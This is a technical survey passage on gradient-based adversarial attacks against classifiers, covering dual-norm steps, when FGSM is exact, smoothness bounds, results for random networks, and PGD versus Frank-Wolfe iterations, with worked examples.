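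The argument works for any norm whose dual is known. A Mahalanobis norm, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) for a positive definite matrix Σ, weights changes in some directions more heavily than in others. Its dual is √(gᵀΣg), and the best step is εΣg/√(gᵀΣg). Suppose Σ is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, so that the norm gives a change in the first coordinate half the weight of an equal change in either of the others. With g = (3, −4, 0), the step is about ε(1.66, −0.55, 0) and gains 7.2ε. The first coordinate moves three times as far as the second, although its gradient is smaller in magnitude. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use such norms with different matrices for the attacker and the defender. They find that training can protect some directions without reducing accuracy, while protecting others reduces it.

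Group norms treat sets of coordinates together, such as the three colour values of a pixel. If the constraint limits the sum of the groups' ℓ2 norms, the dual norm is the largest ℓ2 norm of any group of gradient entries. The attacker puts the whole perturbation in that group, in the direction of its gradient. Balda and colleagues consider an attacker who may change only one group but may move each of its coordinates by up to ε. The attacker does best by choosing the group with the largest sum of |gᵢ| and taking an FGSM step inside it.

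When the input is a matrix, the nuclear norm of the perturbation is the sum of its singular values. The dual norm of the gradient matrix is its largest singular value. If u and v are the corresponding left and right singular vectors, the best step is εuvᵀ, which has rank one.

In an image, each pixel xᵢ + δᵢ must also stay between 0 and 1. Under the max norm, the attacker can still choose each δᵢ separately, now from the interval between max(−ε, −xᵢ) and min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). The best choice is the upper end where the gradient is positive and the lower end where it is negative. Clipping the FGSM output to [0, 1] gives exactly this perturbation.

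Under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms the coordinates share one budget, and clipping leaves some of it unused. For example, if g = (3, −4, 0), x = (0.5, 0.1, 0.5) and ε = 0.5, the second pixel can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero.

| Norm | FGM step after clipping | Gain | Best step within the range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | (0.5, −0.1, 0) | 1.9 | (0.5, −0.1, 0) | 1.9 |
| ℓ2 | (0.3, −0.1, 0) | 1.3 | (0.49, −0.1, 0) | 1.87 |
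| ℓ1 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 0.4 | (0.4, −0.1, 0) | 1.6 |

To find the best ℓ1 step, the attacker moves the pixel with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next largest, until the budget runs out. For the ℓ2 norm, each δᵢ equals λgᵢ clipped to the interval from −xᵢ to 1 − xᵢ, and the attacker increases λ until the perturbation has norm ε or no pixel can move further.

### When the step is exact

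For a linear model with two classes, FGM can find the true worst case and not just the worst case of an approximation. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be h(m), where m = y(w·x + b) and h never increases as m grows. A perturbation changes m by y⟨w, δ⟩, which is at least −ε‖w‖_*. Some allowed perturbation reaches this limit, and since h is non-increasing, the lowest m gives the highest loss:

max h = h(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_*).

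*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses this argument for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. If h′(m) is negative, the input gradient h′(m)yw is a negative multiple of yw, so the FGM step is also the step that lowers m the most.

The linearised loss is only an approximation, but the step based on it is still the best one, because curvature changes the size of the gain without changing the best direction. In the earlier two-class example, FGSM lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2, which raises the logistic loss from 0.474 to 0.598. The actual gain is therefore 0.124, compared with 0.113 under the linearised loss.

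FGM also needs a nonzero gradient. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is flat for m above 1. If m = 1.2 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the worst-case loss is 0.3, but the gradient at x is zero, so FGM leaves x unchanged. Maurya and colleagues avoid this by computing the step from w instead of the gradient. Their formula is exact for the logistic and hinge losses under any norm.

Single gradient steps also find the worst-case perturbation for linear regression with squared loss. The attacker pushes the prediction further from the target on the side where it already lies, and the worst-case loss is (|w·x − y| + ε‖w‖_*)². If the prediction is exactly right, both directions increase the loss equally, and the gradient is again zero.

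With three or more classes, exactness can fail even for a linear model. Suppose there is a single input x = 0 and a budget of 1. The true class has score 0, and the two wrong classes have scores x − 1.1 and −3x − 2.5. The first wrong class is enough more probable than the second to make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss positive, so FGM moves to x = 1. The prediction is still correct there, with scores of 0, −0.1 and −5.5. At x = −1 the scores are 0, −2.1 and 0.5, and the prediction is wrong. The nearest-class method finds distances of 1.1 and 0.83 to the boundaries with the two wrong classes, so it correctly moves in the negative direction.

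### Adversarial logistic regression

Because the worst case has a closed form, training against it needs no separate attack. For logistic regression, the loss to minimise is the sum over the training examples of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_*)).

Under the max norm, ‖w‖_* is the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that PGD doesn't improve on a single step in this setting, since one step already solves the attacker's problem.

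The formula resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss to keep the weights small, but here the norm is inside the logarithm. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 1. For an example with m = −5, which the model gets badly wrong, the attack adds 0.996 to the loss. It adds 0.62 at m = 0 and only 0.011 at m = 5. Weight decay with coefficient ε would add 1 in every case.

Adversarial training therefore stops penalising the weights once the model is confident and correct, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. They considered weight decay more pessimistic, and found that it overestimates the possible damage even more in deep networks. On MNIST, their maxout networks trained well on FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the training error above 5%.

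For small ε, the extra loss on each example is about ε‖w‖_* times the probability the model gives the wrong class, so the total penalty depends on how well the model fits. Zuo (2018) proves a large-sample version of this for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*. Compared with the lasso (regression with an ℓ1 penalty), FGSM training automatically scales the penalty by the noise level, but it adds a bias when positive and negative errors are not balanced.

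Ribeiro and colleagues use this scaling to set a default budget for linear regression that does not require knowing the noise level. When they predicted traits of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, adversarial training with the default budget explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation. When they attacked the test data of seven other regression problems, the adversarially trained model did better on all seven.

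Huang and colleagues prove that the adversarial logistic loss is convex in the weights, although the extra term alone is not. Ordinary logistic regression is known to have no finite minimiser when a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, because larger weights always reduce the loss. Huang and colleagues also show that the adversarial loss does have a finite minimum in this case if the budget is large enough that the perturbed classes overlap.

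### Where training converges

If the classes remain separable after every allowed perturbation, the weights still grow without limit, and the question is which direction they take. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, answer it for max-norm attacks on linear logistic regression without a bias term. They study gradient descent on the whole training set with a constant step size. For any positive step size, however large, the direction w/‖w‖₂ converges to the unit vector that maximises the smallest value of

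y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

over the training examples. This is the max-margin direction for the perturbed data. Li and colleagues had proved convergence to the same direction in 2020, but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension.

Feng and Paudice use a small data set that shows how the result differs from ordinary training. It has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, and they set ε = 1/4. Ordinary logistic regression converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45), which maximises the margin on the clean points. Under attack, the second coordinate of the first point can fall to zero. A positive second weight then adds nothing to that point's score, and the robust direction is (1, 0).

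Convergence is slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and on this two-point data set it shrinks at that rate. The expression is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

The results for the loss are less favourable. On any fixed data set that meets the separability condition, the adversarial loss falls roughly as 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. But no single rate holds for all data sets. For every ε and every number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds its lowest possible value by at least a constant that depends only on ε. The loss also increases infinitely often. In ordinary logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and large step sizes can speed up training.

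### Sharing a budget across a data set

So far every input has had its own budget. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, let the attacker share one budget across the whole data distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. If the attacker moves each input by δ and leaves its label unchanged, a distance limit of order a allows any choice for which

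(average of ‖δ‖^a)^(1/a) ≤ ε.

When a = ∞, this is the usual limit of ε on each input, but a finite a lets the attacker perturb some inputs less in order to perturb others more.

Hölder's inequality now applies a second time. An input with gradient g that receives a budget of r gains r‖g‖_*, so the attacker has to divide the budget to maximise the average of r‖g‖_*. Let 1/a + 1/b = 1, and let Υ be (average of ‖g‖_*^b)^(1/b). The best allocation is

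r = ε (‖g‖_* / Υ)^(b−1),

and the average linearised loss rises by εΥ. This is the FGM formula again, with inputs in place of coordinates. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a Lipschitz loss and a above 1, the true worst-case average loss differs from this approximation by an amount that shrinks faster than ε. When a is infinite, b − 1 is zero and every input receives ε, which gives FGM, or FGSM under the max norm.

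When a = 2, the size of each perturbation is proportional to the dual norm of the input's gradient. Suppose a data set has two inputs whose gradients have dual norms 1 and 7. Then Υ = 5, and the inputs receive budgets of 0.2ε and 1.4ε. The average gain is 5ε, compared with 4ε if both receive ε.

This allocation works poorly with the cross-entropy loss if the attacker wants to cause errors rather than just raise the average loss. Inputs that the model already misclassifies tend to have large gradients, so they would take much of the budget even though perturbing them causes no new errors. Bai and colleagues replace the cross-entropy with a loss based on the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They set this loss to zero for misclassified inputs, which then receive no perturbation. In their experiments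 on CIFAR-10, this loss gave stronger distributional attacks than either the cross-entropy or the same logit-based loss without the cut-off.

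## How close does one step come to the true worst case?

The fast gradient method maximises the linearised loss exactly, so it can miss the true worst case only where the real loss differs from the linearised one. How much they differ depends on how quickly the gradient changes as the input moves away from x.

### The smoothness bound

Fix the parameters and the label, and write the loss as ℓ(x). Suppose that for any two inputs u and v in the perturbation set

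‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖_* ≤ L‖u − v‖.

The smallest L for which this holds is the smoothness constant. It measures changes in the input in the attacker's norm and changes in the gradient in the dual norm. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the loss changes by

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = ∫₀¹ ⟨∇ℓ(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt.

Subtracting ⟨g, δ⟩ from both sides leaves the integral of ⟨∇ℓ(x + tδ) − g, δ⟩ on the right. The gradient at x + tδ differs from g by at most Lt‖δ‖, so the integrand is at most Lt‖δ‖² and the integral at most L‖δ‖²/2. The linearised loss therefore differs from the true loss by at most Lε²/2 anywhere in the perturbation set.

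FGM raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖_*, so it changes the real loss by at least ε‖g‖_* − Lε²/2. No allowed perturbation can raise the real loss by more than ε‖g‖_* + Lε²/2. FGM therefore falls short of the true maximum by at most Lε², and it always raises the loss when ε is below 2‖g‖_*/L.

If ‖g‖_* = 5 and L = 100, for example, that limit is 0.1:

| ε | Linearised gain | Largest possible error | FGM gains at least | No attack gains more than |
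|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At a tenth of the limit, FGM achieves at least 82% of the best possible gain. At the limit itself, the bound guarantees nothing.

The constant factor in the bound Lε² cannot be improved. For example, a one-dimensional loss might change by 0.1δ − δ|δ| when the input moves by δ. Its slope is 0.1 − 2|δ|, so L = 2. With ε = 1, FGM moves to δ = 1 because the slope at the starting point is positive. This lowers the loss by 0.9, while moving to δ = −1 would have raised it by 0.9. The shortfall is therefore 1.8, and the bound is 2. If the 0.1 is replaced by smaller positive values, the shortfall approaches 2.

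The bound can also be close to the actual error for ordinary models. In the earlier logistic regression example, with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.1, the linearised loss underestimated the gain by 0.0108. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so L under the max norm is at most (2 + 1)²/4 = 2.25, which gives an error bound of 0.01125.

A ReLU network has no finite smoothness constant if its gradient jumps inside the perturbation set, so its linearisation error has to be bounded or measured another way.

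### Why the max norm weakens the guarantee

Let L₂ be the smoothness constant for the ℓ2 norm and L_∞ the constant for the max norm, whose dual is the ℓ1 norm. In d dimensions, the ℓ1 norm of a vector is at most √d times its ℓ2 norm, and its ℓ2 norm is at most √d times its max norm. Applying the first inequality to the change in the gradient and the second to the change in the input gives L_∞ ≤ dL₂.

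The loss ‖x‖₂²/2 reaches this limit. Its gradient is x, so L₂ = 1, and moving every coordinate by 1 changes each of the d gradient entries by 1, for a total change of d. If the loss curves along only one coordinate, the two constants are equal.

The largest FGSM step guaranteed to raise the loss depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across coordinates. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model, with d = 3,072, has ‖g‖₂ = 1, L₂ = 1 and L_∞ = 3,072 at some image. An ℓ2 step is guaranteed to raise the loss if ε is below 2. For FGSM the limit is 2‖g‖₁/3,072, and ‖g‖₁ ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to about 55, when all entries have the same size. The limit is therefore between 0.00065 and 0.036, or 0.17 and 9.2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The common choice of ε = 8/255 is within the guarantee only if the gradient is spread almost evenly.

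An uneven gradient is a problem because FGSM moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by the full ε. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the loss by δ₁ − (δ₁² + … + δ_d²)/2, plus a tiny positive slope in each of the other coordinates. The FGSM step raises the loss by about ε through the first coordinate, but curvature across all d coordinates lowers it by dε²/2, so the step reduces the loss overall once ε exceeds about 2/d. An ℓ2 step would hardly move the other coordinates and would avoid most of this decrease.

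### The convex case

A convex function never lies below its linearisation. If the loss is convex in the input, then

ℓ(x + δ) ≥ ℓ(x) + ⟨g, δ⟩,

and FGM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖_*, however large ε is. The linearised loss can now err in only one direction, which halves the largest possible shortfall to Lε²/2.

The step can miss the worst case even when the loss is convex. In the earlier example with three classes and linear scores, the loss is convex and starts at 0.35 on the clean input. FGM moves to x = 1 and raises the loss to 0.65, but the loss at x = −1 is 1.02.

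Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so it is also convex in the input whenever the logits are linear functions of the input. For such a softmax model, *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (Dou, Osher and Wang, 2018) uses Jensen's inequality on the softmax probabilities to prove that FGSM never lowers the loss for any positive ε. Convexity gives the stronger result that the loss rises by at least ε‖g‖₁.

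The convex argument applies to a ReLU network when ε is small enough that no allowed perturbation can switch a unit on or off, because the logits are then linear over the whole perturbation set. For a network with one hidden layer and first weight matrix W, this holds if every entry of Wx is nonzero and ε is less than the smallest absolute entry of Wx divided by the largest row sum of absolute weights in W.

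This condition is very restrictive for networks of ordinary size. A unit with 3,072 weights of average size 0.02 has a row sum of about 61. If its input is 0.01 from zero, ε must be below 0.00016, about a twenty-fifth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

For deeper networks, Dou and colleagues assume directly that no unit's input changes sign. They also give an explicit limit on ε, but it divides only by the norm of each individual layer and does not account for amplification in earlier layers. Suppose the first layer multiplies two inputs by 10, and a unit in the second layer subtracts the second result from the first. At x = (1, 0.9), this unit receives 10 − 9 = 1. The formula allows ε up to 0.5, but moving the inputs towards each other by just over 0.05 each switches the unit off. A correct limit also divides by the norms of the earlier layers.

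Dou and colleagues prove that the loss does not fall under FGSM. They describe these results as showing that FGSM can fool ReLU networks, but the prediction may still be correct.

When the loss is convex, a targeted attack can overshoot the lowest loss for the chosen class. Even for linear logits, Dou and colleagues therefore require ε to be small enough that no gradient entry changes sign during the step. They also used ten targeted steps to try to make a 56-layer network classify CIFAR-10 cats as dogs. The success rate rose until the step size reached about 0.015 and then fell, which is consistent with overshooting, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

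### Why one step succeeds on random networks

For networks with random weights, several groups have proved the stronger result that a single gradient step changes the predicted class. These networks have one output f(x), whose sign is the prediction, and the attacker moves the input along ∇f(x) or −∇f(x), whichever brings the output towards zero. This is the ℓ2 FGM step for a two-class logistic loss, with the model's own prediction as the label.

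A linear function w·x with a random w typically has its decision boundary close to the input, relative to the input's length, when the dimension d is high. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the boundary w·x = 0 is |w·x|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this is about 1/388 of the length of the input. The same is true of a random network if it is nearly linear over that distance.

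Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove this for convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images. They take a fixed number of layers, Gaussian weights and an input whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. Their argument rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

- **The output is small.** There is a constant a with |f(x)| ≤ a. The average squared activation grows by at most a constant factor per layer, so after a fixed number of layers it is still bounded.
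- **The gradient is not small.** There is a constant C > 0 with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C. Each layer preserves at least a constant share of the squared length of a given direction, after allowing for the change in width, and the random output layer is unlikely to cancel what remains.
- **The gradient is nearly constant nearby.** Within distance 2a/C of x, it differs from ∇f(x) by at most C/3. The gradient is spread thinly over a large number of units, so changes in the units' slopes have little effect on it. The difference shrinks as the number of image positions grows.

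Suppose that f(x) is positive, and take one step of length 2a/‖∇f(x)‖ against the gradient. Since ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ C, the step is no longer than 2a/C. If the gradient did not change, the output would fall by 2a. The gradient changes by at most C/3, which is at most a third of its length at x, so the output falls by at least two-thirds of 2a, or 4a/3. The output started no higher than a, so it ends at −a/3 or lower, which changes the prediction. Daniely and Mehalel prove that this happens with probability at least 0.95 when the image is large enough.

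With the constants in the proof, "large enough" means far larger than real images. For a single convolutional layer, the best bound these constants give on the step length is about 14,700. An input with entries no larger than 1 has length at most √d, so it would need more than 200 million coordinates to be that long. The theorem therefore describes how the perturbation scales with input size, but can't be used to predict its length for a particular image.

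### How the theorems developed

The first result of this kind came from Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that the gradient's length stays above a constant near x, but not that its direction stays the same. Their attack therefore uses gradient flow, a continuous path that follows the current gradient at every point. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before, a condition they conjectured was unnecessary.

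Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the path with one step. For smooth activations and inputs of length √d, they showed that the gradient has roughly constant length and the curvature of f is of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity 2‖g‖/L in the smoothness bound is then of order √d, while a step of constant length is enough to change the sign. They also proved a version of the bound that needs no smoothness constant and covers ReLU networks as well. If the gradient changes by at most a fraction r of its length along the step, the actual change in the output is within a fraction r of the predicted change.

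In the experiments, a gradient step of suitable size changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once a network with one hidden layer had more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but had to be larger.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the single-step result to deeper ReLU networks. The narrowest layer before a given point limits how many directions the signal can vary in, which let them control the gradient at all nearby inputs at once. But they also found that a random ReLU network with depth at least d³ and suitably large width is, with probability at least 0.9, almost constant over all inputs of the same length, so it has no adversarial examples among them.

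Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width. They worked out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after the step, which only requires the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, rather than in every direction around x.

| Work | Network | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
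| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed depth | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also at least about d log² d | Smooth or ReLU | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed depth | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth | All layers grow with d, with no upper limit | Almost any continuous function with polynomially bounded slope | One step |
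| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Number of channels cannot grow much between layers | Smooth | One step |

All five results assume independent random weights and measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. The weights are Gaussian, except that Bubeck and colleagues give all the output weights the same size and choose their signs at random. None of the results covers the sign step.

### Random weights and trained weights

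Training undermines the assumptions behind these proofs because it makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the averaging arguments no longer apply. Training also raises the score of the correct class, which can move inputs further from the boundary than they would be in a random network. A step long enough to change the class may then be too long for the linear approximation to hold. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear, and Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can produce networks with some resistance to single steps.

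Some evidence suggests that the predicted distance carries over to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 28. Since d = 784, the predicted distance ‖x‖/√d is 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units for most of the 1,000 images they tested. The search took many steps, so the result does not show that one step would find them.

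Another theorem covers trained networks, but only for very small data sets. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof that two-layer ReLU networks are not robust if they are trained on at most about √d examples and learn to classify all of them correctly. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, √d is about 55, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

### Measurements in trained networks

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures the quantity that matters most for FGM, the largest error of the linearised loss in the perturbation set:

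γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the loss has smoothness constant L, then γ is at most Lε²/2. By the same argument as before, FGM falls short of the true maximum by at most 2γ, even for ReLU networks. The measurement used 50 steps of PGD to search for the largest error, so it can only underestimate γ. The estimates fell as the attacks used in training became stronger.

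*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss. The researchers then trained networks by penalizing curvature directly instead of using adversarial examples, and reported robustness comparable to that of adversarial training. This suggests that low curvature contributes to robustness and is not merely a by-product of it.

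*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training reduced normalised curvature (curvature relative to the length of the gradient) by a factor of more than 1,000. Under the ℓ2 norm, FGM must raise the loss at budgets below 2‖g‖/L, which is 2 divided by the normalised curvature if the curvature at x is typical of the whole perturbation set. In that case, robust training would make this range of budgets over 1,000 times wider.

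However, lower curvature does not always mean greater robustness. The same work compared adversarial training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The model trained with the penalty had slightly lower curvature but was less accurate under attack, at 51.6% compared with 56.2% for the adversarially trained model.

These findings may seem to conflict with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that linearity makes networks vulnerable. The definition of γ resolves this, because it implies that

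robust loss ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖_* + γ(ε, x).

A linear model with a steep gradient has a small γ but a large second term, so it is vulnerable, and one step is enough to show it. A robust model needs both terms to be small. When γ is small, FGM is close to the strongest possible attack, whether or not the model is robust. An ordinarily trained network can have a much larger γ, but FGM still causes many errors because the class boundary is so close to the input. FGSM training is an exception to the general pattern because it can make a network much less linear around its training inputs.

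## What does repeating the step add?

An iterative attack computes the gradient again after each step, so it does not depend only on the gradient at x.

### Steepest ascent followed by projection

PGD combines two operations. From the current perturbation δ, the attacker first takes the step v of norm at most α that most increases the linearised loss at x + δ. This is the FGM step with budget α and the current gradient. The attacker then replaces δ + v with the nearest allowed perturbation in Euclidean distance:

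δ ← P(δ + v).

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the attack in this form for any ℓp norm. Under the max norm, v is α times the sign of the gradient and P clips each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε, which gives iterated FGSM. If the attacker takes T steps of length ε/T, the perturbation stays in the allowed set, so the clipping has no effect.

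The name "projected gradient descent" is misleading, because the attack increases the loss and its step is not the gradient itself. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains why a raw gradient step works badly. Gradients near the clean input are small, so the attack needs a large multiplier to move at all. Steps with that multiplier soon take the perturbed input outside the allowed set, and after projection it hardly moves.

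*Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves that under the max norm, stepping and then projecting, which gives the clipped sign step, maximises the linearised loss over all points within α of the current input and within ε of x. Under the ℓ2 norm, stepping and then projecting can fall short of this maximum. Suppose ε = 1, α = 0.5, the current perturbation is (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1). Stepping and projecting leads to (0.97, 0.25), which raises the linearised loss by 0.22. The point (0.875, 0.484) also meets both limits and raises it by 0.36.

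### Averaging instead of projecting

The Frank-Wolfe method also uses the dual-norm step, but computes it for the whole budget. At each iteration the attacker finds the perturbation v of norm at most ε that is best for the current gradient, and moves part of the way towards it:

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γv.

δ and v are both in the allowed set, so their weighted average is too, and the attack needs no projection. A common choice for γ is 2/(k + 2) at iteration k, starting from k = 0. The first weight is then 1, so the first iteration is exactly FGM.

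A small example shows how both methods behave when one step is too long. Let ε = 1 under the max norm, and suppose a perturbation changes the loss by

h(δ) = δ₁ − 1.25δ₁² + 0.2δ₂.

The gradient is (1 − 2.5δ₁, 0.2), and the largest possible increase in the loss is 0.4, at (0.4, 1). FGSM moves to (1, 1) and lowers the loss by 0.05.

| Iteration | PGD with α = 0.5 | Change in loss | Frank-Wolfe | Change in loss |
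|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.288 | (1, 1) | −0.05 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (−0.33, 1) | −0.272 |
| 3 | (0.5, 1) | 0.388 | (0.33, 1) | 0.394 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.2 | (0.6, 1) | 0.35 |

By the third iteration both attacks are close to the maximum, but neither stays there. PGD alternates forever between its last two points. Frank-Wolfe also overshoots, but its swings shrink as γ falls. An attacker should therefore keep the best input found so far instead of returning the last one.

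*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that, under the max norm, the final Frank-Wolfe perturbation is ε times a weighted average of the gradient signs along the path. A coordinate reaches ε or −ε only if its gradient never changed sign, as with the second coordinate in the example. If no coordinate's gradient changed sign, the attack returns the FGSM perturbation. The size of the perturbation therefore indicates how much the gradient varied, and the paper uses it to decide how many attack steps to take during training.

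Averaging also tends to produce perturbations smaller than ε allows. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet model with ε = 0.05, Chen and colleagues' version succeeded on every image with an average max-norm distortion of 0.019, compared with 0.049 for PGD. It needed 4.8 iterations on average, compared with 8.7 for PGD. FGSM succeeded on only 1.2% of images. The smaller distortion helps an attacker who wants the change to be hard to see, but it is irrelevant to the robust loss.

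Under the ℓ1 norm each Frank-Wolfe iteration adds at most one new coordinate. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, attacked a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 64/255. Ten iterations changed 2.8 of the 3,072 input values on average and reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 92.1%. Their PGD attack only reduced it to 94.2%. However, that attack changed more than 2,900 values in its very first step, whereas steepest ascent under the ℓ1 norm would change one. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of step at least as much as the difference between averaging and projecting. (Their ten-iteration result for a Vision Transformer repeats the ResNet accuracies exactly and looks like a copying error.)

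### The limit of very short steps

As the steps get shorter, the path of an iterative attack approaches a continuous curve. Let u(t) be the input at time t, starting from x. Weigand and colleagues describe the curve by

u′(t) ∈ argmax ⟨v, ∇ℓ(u(t))⟩ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The right-hand side is the set of best steps for a budget of 1. Ties can put several steps in this set, so the condition is a differential inclusion rather than an ordinary differential equation. A differential inclusion requires the velocity to belong to a set.

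Euler's explicit method approximates such a curve by holding the velocity fixed for a short time τ, then recomputing it. One Euler step with τ = ε moves the input by ε times the best unit step, which is FGM, or FGSM under the max norm. Iterating normalised steps means taking more Euler steps with a smaller τ.

The convergence theorem has two versions. In the first, the attacker takes n steps of length ε/n in any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, so the path cannot leave the allowed set. As n grows, some subsequence of these paths converges at every time to a solution of the inclusion. The second version covers attacks that run for any length of time with clipping, but only in the max norm. Both versions require the gradient of the loss to be Lipschitz continuous, which excludes ReLU networks whose gradient jumps.

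The theorem guarantees convergence only along a subsequence because the curve may not be unique. For example, if the loss equals the first coordinate, then (t, 0) and (t, t) both solve the inclusion under the max norm. Weigand and colleagues leave open whether the whole sequence converges, but they expect that it need not under the ℓ1 and max norms.

A solution typically moves at full speed until it reaches a local maximum, then stops. In the example above, the first coordinate rises to 0.4 and stops, while the second continues to 1. The solution therefore ends at the worst case, which neither FGSM nor PGD with α = 0.5 reached.

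The theorem does not guarantee this in general. In the earlier example where the loss changes by 0.1δ − δ|δ| and ε = 1, the continuous curve stops at δ = 0.05, where the slope is zero, after gaining 0.0025. The true maximum, a gain of 0.9, is at δ = −1, and shortening the steps will not take the attack there from x.

Repeated steps from a random starting point can reach the worst input. The slope leads to −1 from any start below −0.05, so a uniformly random start succeeds 47.5% of the time if the steps are short. Ten independent starts would all fail only about 0.16% of the time. In a real network, nobody knows how much of the perturbation set leads to the worst input, so restarts give no comparable guarantee.

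### Why sign steps of fixed length need not settle

PGD cycles in the worked example because its step length does not depend on the gradient's size. Near the maximum, the gradient's first entry alternates between 1 and −0.25, but the first coordinate moves by 0.5 each time. An ordinary gradient step would shrink as the slope flattened.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, write the sign of gᵢ as gᵢ/|gᵢ|. A sign step is then a gradient step in which each coordinate has its own multiplier, α/|gᵢ|. The multiplier grows without limit as gᵢ approaches zero, whereas standard convergence proofs require it to decrease.

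Their remedy, published in February 2026, prevents each multiplier from ever increasing. They apply it to MI-FGSM, a variant of iterated FGSM that replaces the gradient with a momentum vector m, a weighted sum of past gradients, each first divided by its ℓ1 norm. The new update is

dᵢ ← min(1/|mᵢ|, previous dᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + α_t dᵢ mᵢ,

followed by projection. When dᵢ = 1/|mᵢ| the coordinate takes a full sign step. If |mᵢ| later becomes smaller, dᵢ stays where it was and the step shrinks. (The printed algorithm starts every dᵢ at 1. With gradients scaled to ℓ1 norm 1, the attack would then barely change an image, so the experiments presumably used a different scaling.)

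Tao and colleagues prove that after T iterations the loss at the average of the iterates is within O(1/√T) of the maximum. They assume the loss is concave on the perturbation set, its gradient is bounded there, α_t falls as 1/√t and the momentum weight decays geometrically. In their experiments, they kept α_t constant and returned the last iterate, so the theorem does not cover the attack they tested.

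Concavity of the loss is a strong assumption. Tao and colleagues call it mild because the perturbation set is small and a successful attack raises the loss, but neither fact implies concavity. In any region where a ReLU network's logits are linear in the input, the cross-entropy loss is convex, so it can be concave there only if it is linear.

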